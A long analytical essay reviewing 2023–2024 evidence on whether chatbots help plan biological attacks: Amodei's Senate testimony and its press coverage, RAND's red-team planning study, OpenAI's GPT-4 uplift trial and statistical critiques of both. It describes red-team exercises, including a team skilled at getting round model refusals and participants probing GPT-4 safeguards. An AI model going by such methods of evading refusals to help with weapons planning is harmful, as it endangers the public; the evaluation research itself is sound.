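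Amodei acknowledged that such tests were immature. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, contrasted Anthropic's use of experts with another company's apparent use of graduate students. Amodei replied that testers can trust a method in good faith and find out later that its results were misleading. He asked for third-party tests and public money to improve testing, and warned that regulation without real measurement would be "a rubber stamp". In writing, he accepted that strict testing might bring "a substantial slowdown in AI development". IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported sceptics' suspicion that hyping AI's potential helps companies sell it. Amodei's acceptance of a slowdown counts somewhat against that suspicion.

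### What reporters left out

Amodei himself left out the first qualification, the clause about guardrails, in his spoken opening statement, though he kept "incompletely and unreliably", "substantial risk" and the timeframe of two to three years. He came closest to it near the end of the hearing, when he said that without something "restraining what can be done with AI systems" people were "going to have a really bad time". A reporter who relied on the opening statement would not have heard the forecast as conditional.

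Blumenthal had read the written version, but he also shortened the forecast. In his opening remarks, he said several witnesses had put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and added that it might be less.

The Reuters story, Bartz (2023), *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, quoted Amodei as saying that current models can "fill in some of these steps" but left out the next words, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". It also quoted him as calling this a grave threat "By enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". That sentence is in neither the official record nor the unofficial transcript by Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*. In both, he mentions such attacks at the end of a sentence about what AI might make possible in two to three years. Bartz did report that Amodei called this a medium-term risk. She also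 wrote that, in his view, AI was not yet capable of helping to build a biological weapon, which is more reassuring than what he had said. TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) reused the story under a headline about human extinction and introduced Amodei as a senator.

Other outlets put the strongest version of the forecast first. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) opened with the claim that AI was "much closer than anticipated" to helping produce weapons of mass destruction, but gave no timeframe. The Washington Times (2023) began with a warning that AI tools "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons", though it included the hedges further down. IBJ led with the short end of the range, "as little as two years".

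Kasperowicz (2023) gave the most faithful account in *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns*, a Fox News story that quoted nearly the whole passage. In a copy on the Mammoth Times site, the summary line included the words "if left unchecked", the closest any of these stories came to stating Amodei's written condition.

| Version | Help now incomplete and unreliable | "Substantial risk" | Two to three years | Only without guardrails |
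|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written testimony | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spoken statement | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kasperowicz | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Washington Times | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| IBJ | No | No | Yes | No |
| Bartz | No | No | No | No |
| Bloomberg | No | No | No | No |

The cuts mattered for Amodei's credibility when the null results came out in January 2024. The results fitted his full testimony's description of current models fairly well, but someone who remembered only the claim that AI was much closer than expected to producing such weapons could reasonably take them as a refutation.

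### From the hearing to the executive order

The concern had reached the government before Amodei testified. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had raised similar points in the Senate in March. Anthropic had warned the UN Security Council earlier in July, as The Washington Times noted. Four days before the hearing, seven AI companies had promised the White House to test their models for dangers, including biosecurity risks. Reuters' *Alarmed by AI's potential, US Senate to summon experts* (2023) reported that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer planned further hearings on possible legislation.

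President Biden acted first, signing *Executive Order 14110* on AI on 30 October 2023. It told the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report on them, including the results of any red-teaming on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop or use biological weapons. Its definition of a dangerous model included one that could substantially lower the barrier to such weapons for non-experts, even if the developer had added safeguards. Officials would therefore consider what a model could do without its safeguards, which is also the sensible way to test Amodei's forecast.

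The order also called for a report to the President on the biological risks of AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asked what framework the experts would use to judge the risk "with and without AI tools", and whether they would consult life scientists as well as weapons specialists. Anthropic had left the first question, about uplift, for later. Vice President Kamala Harris was less cautious and, according to Matsakis, spoke two days after the order of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions".

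Another provision, on synthetic DNA ordered from commercial suppliers, led to a screening framework tied to federal research funding. According to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, the framework has suppliers attest that they check their customers and the sequences ordered, keep records, and report suspicious orders to the FBI. Screening was worth having whether or not Amodei was right, because it can stop an attacker who learned from a textbook as well as one who learned from a chatbot. Soice and colleagues had also asked for screening, and it fits 1a3orn's blocker principle.

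President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, before the period Amodei had forecast began, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. A later order on biological research included steps to strengthen DNA screening, but NTI, a non-profit security organisation, thought the policy still needed incentives for suppliers to comply. In June 2026, weeks before the forecast period ended, Amodei and the heads of other AI companies asked Congress to make screening compulsory across the industry. Fortune (2026) reported that suppliers were still doing some screening voluntarily.

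## RAND's red-team study of attack planning

Unlike the MIT exercises, RAND's study had a control group. In 2023, 45 researchers worked in teams of three, playing terrorists and other attackers, and wrote plans for a biological attack. Some teams had a language model and the internet, and others had only the internet. RAND published examples of the models' answers in October, before it knew whether they had helped anyone, and published the comparison in January 2024. Teams with a model did slightly worse than teams without one, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

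### The October examples

RAND released its interim report on 16 October 2023, two weeks before President Biden signed his executive order. *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), a RAND newsletter item from the day after the report, gave two examples. One team had asked a model about obtaining and spreading a pathogen, and another had asked for a cover story that would help it acquire one. RAND cautioned that it "remains to be seen" whether this was a new level of threat beyond what people could already find online.

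Gizmodo opened its story with references to *Terminator* and *The Matrix* but quoted the report's version of that caveat. Dark Reading's *Chatbot Offers Roadmap for How to Conduct a Bio Weapons Attack*, by the journalist Nate Nelson, omitted it. The article called the study "alarming" and said that chatbots stripped of their safeguards could give "in-depth, accurate instructions". RAND had not yet shown that anyone could use the answers. Its teams had also used ordinary models, rather than the "uncensored" ones the article described, and had to find prompts that would get past refusals.

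The cover story appeared again in the final report of 25 January 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Mouton, Lucas and Guest now listed it among four "unfortunate outputs", meaning answers that were troubling but no more harmful than material already on the internet. They had checked the answers against public health websites and published papers. They had known about such answers in October, but by January they could also compare the plans of teams that had a model with those of teams that didn't.

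### Fifteen teams and a nine-point scale

Mouton and colleagues wrote four scenarios, each specifying the attacker's aims, location, target population and resources. The attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. Three teams, assigned at random, worked on each scenario. One team had only the internet, and the other two each had the internet and one of two unidentified models, labelled LLM A and LLM B.

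Each of these twelve main teams was supposed to include a strategist, someone with relevant experience in biology and someone who knew language models. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours, so a team could spend up to 240 hours on its plan, compared with the one hour the MIT students had. Three extra teams with different backgrounds, all with access to a language model, brought the total to fifteen.

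Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (catastrophic flaws) to 9 (no flaws). Scores of 1 to 3 meant "untenable", 4 to 6 "problematic" and 7 to 9 "satisfactory". The experts first scored the plans separately and then met for two days. For each plan, the expert who had given the lowest score explained it, the one who had given the highest replied, and everyone scored the plan again after a discussion.

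An attack needs both workable biology and a workable operation, so the researchers calculated a plan's "viability" by multiplying the two scores and taking the square root. A plan that scores 5 on one and 1 on the other gets a viability score of 2.2, while a plan that scores 3 on both gets 3.0, although both plans average 3.

### Slightly lower scores with a model

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
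|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher on average than teams with only the internet. The p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large from luck alone, was 0.87. Teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower than the internet-only teams (p = 0.25), and the eight teams with either LLM scored 0.22 points lower on average (p = 0.64). No plan came close to "satisfactory".

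The chat logs and interviews suggest why the models helped so little. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of its users went back to searching the web. LLM B answered more readily, but slowly, in small pieces and with errors that users had to check. One team using LLM B thought the model "maybe slowed us down even". Another said it had found the information it needed, but received the lowest score of the twelve. This mismatch is a reason to be wary of the Llama 2 exercise, after which several participants believed that someone with laboratory skills could succeed.

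The result closest to showing a benefit came from the security experts, who scored teams with LLM A an average of 0.88 points above the internet-only teams (p = 0.14). RAND's researchers attributed this to chance, noting that they had made four such comparisons (two models, each scored on biology and operations) and that the teams with a model scored lower in the other three. They are probably right, though with four teams per model they could not rule out a real benefit. At least one LLM A team seems to have scored well on operations because its biology had gone wrong and it had put its effort elsewhere.

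### How large an effect twelve teams could detect

Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point. The published scores give about the same figure. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was about 0.58 points among the four internet-only teams and about 1.0 among the eight teams with a model. The standard error of the difference, roughly how far luck would typically move the gap between the two averages, is therefore √(0.58²/4 + 1.0²/8), or about 0.46 points. With so few teams, a gap has to be about 2.2 standard errors, or 1.0 point, to be statistically significant.

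But 1.0 point is the smallest *observed* gap that would have counted as significant. If the models truly improved plans by 1.0 point, luck would push the observed gap below that about half the time, and the study would miss the effect. For the study to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting an improvement, the true improvement would have to be about 1.4 points, enough to raise the average internet-only plan from 3.5 to 4.9. For the 95% chance that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, it would have to be about 1.9 points.

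The 95% confidence interval for the two models' average effect, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. This is decent evidence that the models did not, on average, improve plans by a whole point. For LLM A alone, the interval runs from a loss of about 1.8 points to a gain of about 2.0, so the study provides very little evidence about whether that model helped. Averaging the two models could also obscure a benefit from one if the other made plans worse.

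RAND estimated that it would need ten times as many teams for a difference of 0.22 points to be significant, which looks optimistic. With the same spread of scores and the usual two-sided test, it would need about sixteen times as many, or nearly 200 teams, and about twice that for 80% power. Funders are unlikely to pay for 400 teams of three to work for seven weeks, and a difference of 0.22 points probably wouldn't matter anyway. A study that could reliably detect a difference of half a point would be more useful, though it would still need roughly 80 teams.

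With so few teams, one odd plan can also change the result. In the fourth scenario, the internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise, and the researchers suspected the team had underperformed. Without that scenario, the teams with a model would have trailed by about 0.56 points instead of 0.22.

### When every plan fails

All fifteen plans fell short of "satisfactory", so a model could have fixed several serious flaws in a plan without making it workable. Researchers call this a floor effect. Similarly, if an exam is so hard that everyone fails, the pass rate can't show whether a tutor helped. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had the same problem because so few novices finished.

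The floor effect only partly weakens RAND's result. Plans were scored on a graded scale, and the main teams' scores ranged from 1.98 to 5.11, so a model had room to raise them. A model that turned typical plans into satisfactory ones would have added about 3.5 points, which even this small study would almost certainly have detected. The floor effect mostly hides partial help, such as solving one of a plan's problems when the others would still make it fail.

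RAND's method of combining the scores also hides some of that help. The LLM A team in the third scenario scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, giving a viability score of 2.37. With an operations score of 3.00, its viability score would have been 1.94, so the extra 1.5 points added only 0.43. The same improvement would have added 0.80 with the internet-only team's biology score of 4.25. This method is reasonable for judging whether the attack would work, since a good operation cannot make up for very poor biology. But it could hide progress that would matter once a later model got the biology right.

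Mouton and colleagues gave three possible reasons for their null result besides the models' limits. The participants may have been poor stand-ins for real attackers, the study's design may have prevented realistic plans, or biological attacks may be very hard to plan. As they acknowledged, the first two could produce a null result even if the models were dangerous. To support the third, they cited a database in which only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years were biological. That is about 0.02%, not the 0.0001% printed in the report.

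### Novices and refusals

Warnings about chatbots mostly concern people without training, but most participants in RAND's main comparison were researchers with relevant experience. Two of the extra teams lacked substantial experience with biology or language models. Both had a chatbot and received the lowest and third-lowest scores of the fifteen teams, so it plainly didn't make them competent planners. But they might have done even worse without it. No similar team worked with only the internet, so RAND's study provides no estimate of uplift for novices.

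The third extra team consisted of people skilled at getting round a model's refusals. The researchers added it after seeing other teams struggle, and its plan scored 5.24, the highest of all. However, only four experts scored the plan, and they skipped the formal discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than 0.5 points on average. A similar reduction would have put the plan below the best one from the main teams. The researchers also concluded from the logs that the team succeeded mainly by reading the academic literature carefully, with very little help from the model.

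No team had a model without safeguards, so RAND's null result reflects the combined effect of the models' knowledge and their safeguards. That combination is the right thing to test when a company is deciding whether its existing chatbot is safe to offer to the public. The result is much less informative about open-weight models such as Llama 2, because others can remove their refusals. It is also a poor test of Amodei's forecast, which was about what later models could do without guardrails.

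*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) also points out that no group had access to a model but not the internet. Such a group would show how much information a model can provide by itself, but it would show little about marginal risk, because real attackers can search the web.

### The report and the announcement

In the final report, Mouton and colleagues wrote that planning a biological attack "currently lies beyond" the models' capability frontier, the limit of the tasks they can usefully help with. They reasonably based this claim partly on the chat logs, but the scores alone can't establish it. Elsewhere in the report, they wrote more cautiously that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

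They also stated that they had not measured how far the task exceeded the abilities of existing models. The next generation of models might be able to manage it, or it might be too complex for any language model. Their scale could have given a rough idea of how good the plans were, but it couldn't measure how much better a model would have to become to improve them.

RAND's announcements were more definite. *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), a RAND newsletter item published on the same day as the report, said that existing models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack" and concluded that they "do not increase the operational risk". The item said that research should continue as models evolved, but it gave neither the number of teams nor the size of effect the study could have detected. RAND's catalogue summary is better worded,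 saying that using the models "did not measurably change the risk", but even that is too broad for a study of plans.

News coverage repeated the stronger wording. DailyAI (2024) took the result to mean that ChatGPT would not tell people anything they couldn't already Google, although RAND hadn't said whether ChatGPT was one of its models. DailyAI also wrote that the study confirmed the view of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that a chatbot might save some time over a search engine but an attacker would still need to do hard laboratory work. RAND's findings fit his claim about search engines, but they could not confirm his claim about laboratory work because RAND's teams did none.

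### Walsh's criticism

Besides objecting that RAND had studied only planning, Walsh noted that the same differences in score could have been statistically significant with many more participants. That is true, but participants with a model scored lower overall, so a larger trial that found the same gap would have been evidence that models made planning worse. The better objection to the small sample is that the true effect may have been positive even though the observed one was negative.

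Walsh's complaint about the unnamed models is stronger. Mouton and colleagues withheld the names so that readers would not judge a particular model by individual examples. But without them, nobody can repeat the test on the same model or tell which later ones are much more capable. The two models also differed noticeably in how often they refused, so readers can't tell whether the result would have held for the other leading chatbots of that summer. Walsh did credit RAND with letting teams choose how to pursue their goals, which he thought made its findings more general than those of OpenAI's single-scenario trial.

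He also wanted researchers to look at why plans failed, because plans with equally low scores may have very different flaws. This would be the most useful addition to a study limited by a floor effect. The authors similarly proposed splitting the biology and operations scores into finer categories. If plans written with a model consistently had fewer flaws of one kind, that would suggest the model had helped somewhat, even if every plan still failed.

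Walsh made a small mistake about the team that was skilled at getting round refusals. He wrote that its members were adept at interpreting academic literature about chatbots, but RAND meant literature on biology. The correction strengthens his broader point, taken from the report, that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a model.

### Models after the summer of 2023

The study is good evidence that two chatbots available in the summer of 2023, with their safeguards in place, did not greatly improve attack planning by fairly expert teams. It is a much better test than the MIT exercises, and it came from people with no obvious wish to play down the danger. RAND's head, Jason Matheny, had raised the danger in the Senate, and Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, supplied 18 of the 45 participants and two of the eight scorers. Their involvement in a study with this result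 counts against 1a3orn's suspicion that researchers in this field were running studies that could only support the warnings.

The result can't be assumed to hold for later models, because most of the reasons the teams gave for getting so little help were faults that developers could fix. A newer model might answer faster and make fewer mistakes, and someone might remove its refusals. According to DailyAI, Mouton said that current models' failure to close the knowledge gap didn't mean future ones would fail too. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites the study and specifies that it tested models "as of summer 2023".

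Other RAND researchers later reached a different conclusion about newer models. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that safety assessments had relied too heavily on inadequate tests and on tacit knowledge as a barrier, and might be creating a false sense of security. By August 2026, RAND was proposing nine strategies against attackers who use AI to design and release a biological weapon, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Neither development shows that the 2024 result was wrong about the models tested. Having teams work on the same four scenarios with newer models would show more directly how much had changed.

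## OpenAI's GPT-4 trial with experts and students

On 31 January 2024, six days after RAND's final report, OpenAI published a trial in which 100 people, working alone, answered written questions in a single session. Half of them could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. People with GPT-4 scored higher on almost every task, but OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant. It added in a footnote that a simpler analysis would have given a significant result, and Gary Marcus based much of his critique on that footnote.

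### Five questions in an afternoon

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, 25 people chosen at random could use only the internet, and the other 25 could also use GPT-4. Everyone did the same five tasks in random order, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. OpenAI called the stages ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release.

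Gryphon Scientific, Casagrande's firm, wrote the tasks and based each on a different biological agent so that nobody could combine the answers into one recipe. So Walsh was probably wrong to write that the trial covered a single scenario. But participants had five fixed tasks, and so had far less freedom than RAND's teams.

The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. OpenAI thought this version too sensitive to give to the students, who used the ordinary one. Neither version could browse the web, though participants could search it themselves. Supervised sessions lasted up to five hours. Only two people ran out of time, and the typical participant took about three hours.

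A virologist from Gryphon graded the answers from 1 to 10 without being told who had used GPT-4. A second expert confirmed the grades, and a language model checked them again. The graders scored accuracy (whether an answer included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the necessary details) and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

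Anyone who missed a basic step got no credit for the more advanced steps that followed. OpenAI reasoned that an early failure would prevent later success. Walsh objected that someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. The rule also makes scores vary more, because a person can lose several points for one mistake, and this makes a real effect harder to detect.

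### Higher scores, no significant difference

With GPT-4, experts scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness. Students gained 0.25 and 0.41 points. OpenAI warned that the gains in completeness might partly reflect how the answers were written, since models produce long answers and people searching the web don't always write down every detail they find. GPT-4 didn't make the tasks faster to complete or easier for participants. Innovation scores were low in every group.

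OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy on each task. Only a 10 meant someone had completed the task, but OpenAI reasoned that scores close to 10 were worrying too. More people reached 8 with GPT-4 on almost every task, though again the differences weren't significant. A threshold of 7 gave similar results. A threshold of 9 wasn't very informative, because hardly anyone scored that high except on ideation.

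### What correcting for 50 tests does

OpenAI compared the groups on five measures, for five tasks and two cohorts, which makes 50 tests. A test at the usual 5% level gives a false positive one time in twenty when there is no effect. Even if GPT-4 were useless, OpenAI could expect two or three "significant" results by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

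To prevent this, OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 50 tests, a result is significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/50, or 0.001. If GPT-4 users scored higher on one task with a p-value of 0.01, the difference would be significant before the correction but not after it.

The correction greatly reduces statistical power. Suppose GPT-4 raised experts' scores on some task by 0.7 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. With 25 people in each group, a single test for improvement would detect it nearly four times in five without the correction, but less than one time in four with it. A larger trial would have more power, but OpenAI limited this one to 100 people partly because of cost and partly because every participant learns something about creating biological threats.

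OpenAI wanted the trial to serve as a "tripwire", an early sign that a model needed more caution and further testing. It wrote that the usual statistical methods were designed mainly to avoid false positives, but that with dangerous models a false negative could do much more harm. This is a good argument, and it makes OpenAI's choice of such a strict correction rather odd.

### Marcus's objection

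In February 2024, Marcus argued that OpenAI should not have used the correction. He wrote that it is meant for researchers who search through many unrelated comparisons with no clear hypothesis, whereas this trial had one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate. OpenAI's footnote partly supports him, because the company acknowledged there that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

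The footnote gives no p-value and doesn't make clear whose accuracy it refers to. A news report quoted in the blog post *OpenAI says there’s only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons* applied it to all participants, while Marcus applied it mainly to the experts. It almost certainly doesn't refer to the students alone, because their gain of 0.25 points would be significant only if the standard deviation of their average scores were about half a point, which is implausibly small on a ten-point scale. OpenAI also used one-sided tests, which test only for improvement and make a positive result easier to reach. The difference might not have been significant in a standard two-sided test.

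Some correction for multiple comparisons was reasonable, because OpenAI had five measures and two cohorts and doesn't seem to have named one main comparison in advance. But 50 tests was far too many to correct for when the main question was overall accuracy. Testing only overall accuracy, once in each cohort, would have set the significance threshold at 0.025, and testing all five measures once in each cohort would have set it at 0.005. Readers can't tell from the write-up whether the experts' gain would have met either threshold, though OpenAI provided its raw data.

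Marcus's other evidence is weaker because he treated the results of five tasks as independent. On each task, more experts with GPT-4 than with only the internet scored at least 8, and he compared this to five coins all landing tails, which happens one time in 32. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if chance had put a few stronger biologists in the GPT-4 group, that group would have tended to lead on every task.

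Marcus also wrote that 4 of 25 experts "succeeded" at the formulation task with GPT-4, compared with 1 of 25 without it. He was counting experts who scored at least 8, which OpenAI didn't treat as completing the task. If GPT-4 had made no difference and five of the 50 experts would have reached 8 regardless, chance alone would have put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. Marcus had also picked this task from ten sets of results, five for each cohort.

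OpenAI's appendix includes a test that Marcus didn't discuss. The researchers added up each person's high scores across the five tasks and compared the totals. Experts with GPT-4 did better than those without it, and OpenAI called the effect "moderately large", but the difference was not statistically significant. Marcus had wanted an overall comparison like this, although this one counted only scores above a threshold, which, as he pointed out, throws away information. The appendix also names the statistical tests, which he had accused OpenAI of leaving out.

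GPT-4 without refusals probably helped experts somewhat with these tasks. OpenAI came close to this conclusion in its discussion, writing that access to the research version "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". Marcus's complaint about underreporting therefore applies more to the headline finding than to the full write-up. He was right that the result deserved a follow-up with more experts and a single test chosen beforehand. If the footnote refers to experts, and their scores varied as much as it allows, a trial with about 55 experts in each group would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.88 points.

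### How much help should cause concern

Statistical significance would still not have shown whether a gain of 0.88 points was dangerous, because even a trivial gain becomes significant in a large enough trial. OpenAI wrote that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information should cause serious concern.

Six weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had defined four levels of risk. A model would reach "medium" if it gave existing experts "meaningfully improved assistance" in creating a known threat. It would reach "high" if it gave that kind of help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course. OpenAI promised not to release a model that was still "high" with safeguards in place. The trial's expert and student cohorts fit these two levels well, but OpenAI had not defined "meaningfully" numerically, so no score in the trial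 could show that GPT-4 had reached either level.

Points on a ten-point scale are also a poor guide to danger, because an attacker has to complete every stage. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of getting each of five stages right. Their chance of getting all five right is about 3%. If a chatbot raises the chance at each stage to 60%, the overall chance rises to about 8%, so more than twice as many people would have a complete set of answers. But if hardly any of them could do the laboratory work, the extra answers might make almost no difference.

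A useful threshold would therefore need to refer to people completing the whole task, as Righetti's later one does. The industry still mostly defines its thresholds in words rather than numbers. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes the critical threshold as help that "meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources, or time" that low-skilled attackers need.

Companies can also change who bears the burden of proof. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. *AI and biological risk*, a forecasting post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the model had produced a 2.53-fold uplift in a trial, which Anthropic considered low enough for the risk to be acceptable but too high to rule out that the model had reached its threshold. Under this approach, an uncertain result leads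 to more caution, whereas researchers using a significance test usually report it as no effect.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?*, a post from June 2026, recommends that companies commit in advance to the margins that would make them escalate, so that they have less room to explain results away. OpenAI could have committed, for example, to running a larger trial if the average gain among experts exceeded half a point.

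Small trials still lead to conclusions they can't support. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial comparing how much two models helped novices with a plan. It acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and that one participant was a significant outlier, yet concludes that neither model "offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

### "At most a mild uplift"

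OpenAI said in its summary that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy". Readers could stress "at most" or "uplift", depending on whether they wanted reassurance or were worried.

Both readings appeared within days. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won’t Make a Bioweapon* and VentureBeat's *OpenAI study reveals surprising role of AI in future biological threat creation* quoted the same phrase under very different headlines. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, on the education company DeepLearning.AI's site, restated it as "negligible additional risk". Anders (2024) treated the effect as small but real in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*. DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024) had a more worrying headline, although the outlet had found RAND's study reassuring.

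Technical work also varied in how it described the result. When Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that it would work with OpenAI on further evaluations, it wrote that GPT-4 had "provided a mild uplift", omitting "at most" and the null result. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a sceptical review, listed the study as finding no statistically significant uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) described "at most a mild, non-significant uplift".

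"At most" was also too strong for the data. If the footnote refers to experts and their gain only just passed the uncorrected test, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.2 points to a gain of about 1.9. The true effect could then have been twice what OpenAI observed, which might not be mild. "Threat creation accuracy" is misleading because the participants didn't create anything. A Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore quoted a better version of the sentence, which limited the uplift to "information acquisition".

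### Why OpenAI sounded less sure than RAND

RAND had announced that existing models did not increase the operational risk of an attack. Both studies had null results, but RAND's teams scored slightly lower on average with a model, while OpenAI's participants scored higher with one on almost every task. OpenAI therefore had better reason to mention a possible benefit.

OpenAI suggested several reasons why its results differed from RAND's, including its larger sample, shorter tasks, different scoring and use of a model without refusals. The refusals probably mattered, since they had held back some of RAND's teams and OpenAI's experts met almost none. But the studies differed in so many ways that nobody can tell how much each difference contributed.

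OpenAI also wrote, incorrectly, that RAND had concluded that models do not increase access to information. Mouton and colleagues at RAND had instead scored whole attack plans. Both results could easily be correct, since GPT-4 might help one person answer five questions in an afternoon without improving a plan that three people have seven weeks to research.

The two organisations also had different aims. RAND wanted to know whether the models of summer 2023 made attacks more feasible, a question that could be answered yes or no. OpenAI was presenting a method it planned to reuse, so it had more reason to discuss uncertainty and ask for better thresholds. Walsh noted that a company testing its own product has a perceived conflict of interest, though outside researchers can't always get the unreleased or modified models that a good test needs.

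### Larger gains for experts than for students

The warnings of 2023 were mostly about people without training, but in OpenAI's trial the experts' accuracy improved more than three times as much as the students'. Taken at face value, this suggests GPT-4 was most useful to people who already knew what to ask and could judge the answers, which fits Ouagrham-Gormley's scepticism better than it fits the warnings.

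The comparison is very weak, however, because the two cohorts used different models. OpenAI observed that students with GPT-4 spent a fair amount of time trying to get round its safeguards. By one automated count, about 10% of student conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of expert conversations. Refusals alone may not explain the gap, since most student conversations had none. The experts' research version also differed in other ways. For example, it gave longer lists and more figures, and it more readily cited sources, some of which it had made up.

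Chance could also explain the gap, since with 25 people in each group, a difference of 0.63 points between the two gains is almost certainly not significant. OpenAI declined to compare the cohorts because the students were more educated and experienced than it had expected, with a median age of 25. The students were poor stand-ins for the novices in the warnings, and the trial included nobody without university-level biology.

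In one result that does fit the warnings, GPT-4 brought students up to the level of experts who had only the internet on two tasks, magnification and formulation. But the students' average gains across all five tasks add up to only about 1.25 points, so students without GPT-4 were probably not far behind those experts on the two tasks. OpenAI also found that dangerous information was easier to get online than it had expected, much as 1a3orn had argued, and suggested that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to hold attackers back.

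Marcus responded to the pattern by shifting the warning from non-experts to experts. He worried less about non-experts because few of them reached the 8-point threshold, but thought that even one malicious expert who succeeded would be "huge". That concern is reasonable, because experts can do much of the laboratory work that would stop a novice, so the same information may be more useful to them. But it differs from the claim that chatbots could give the public weapons expertise, since far fewer people have doctorates in biology. Partly for this reason, OpenAI ranked help for experts as less alarming in its framework, arguing that they already have the expertise and also have reputations to lose.

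OpenAI fixed the mismatch between the models in its next trial by randomly assigning both experts and novices to the internet, the ordinary GPT-4o or a version without refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published that August, reported the trial and rated the model's biological risk as low. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) described an automated test covering the same five stages, with a model grading the answers. All the versions without refusals seemed able to bring together information on every stage. This test was much cheaper than recruiting 100 people, but it measured what the models knew, and OpenAI had argued in 2024 that fully measuring how much a model helps its users requires a trial with human participants.

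## How critics used the early results in 2024

In the year after RAND and OpenAI published their null results in January 2024, critics of the warnings made some or all of four claims: current models added little to the risk of a biological attack, the people giving the warnings had overstated their evidence, later models would add little too, and governments therefore had no good reason to regulate. The studies supported the claim about current models fairly well. The claims about later models and regulation needed further premises, which critics often left unstated.

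### Marginal risk as a test for open models

Much of the argument was about open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, published in February 2024 by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and 23 co-authors, proposed six steps for judging such models by their marginal risk. A researcher should name the attackers and what they would do, describe the risk that exists without open models, and describe the defences already in place. They should then give evidence that open models add to the risk, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state the uncertainties and assumptions.

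Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of different kinds of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The biology study was the Llama 2 exercise by Gopal and colleagues, which identified a threat but gave no evidence of marginal risk, much as 1a3orn had complained. They added that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed, but it can't show by itself that open models make society less safe.

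The paper applied its framework to fake sexual images of real people and found that open models already posed considerable marginal risk, because people had used them to make vast numbers of such images and had harmed real victims. For biological weapons, it concluded only that the research was insufficient to determine the marginal risk. Critics who later cited the paper sometimes treated this as a finding that the risk was low.

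A footnote cites the two January studies for the claim that access to language models "does not significantly increase access to information" needed for an attack. That claim is stronger than OpenAI's trial supports, and it repeats OpenAI's misdescription of RAND's. The authors considered it more important that attackers may not be short of information, so governments may do better to intervene at later steps, but neither study tested this.

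Neither study compared an open model with a closed one, although that comparison matters most when a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. The closest evidence was also the least reassuring result: the larger gain among the experts in OpenAI's study, who used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse their requests.

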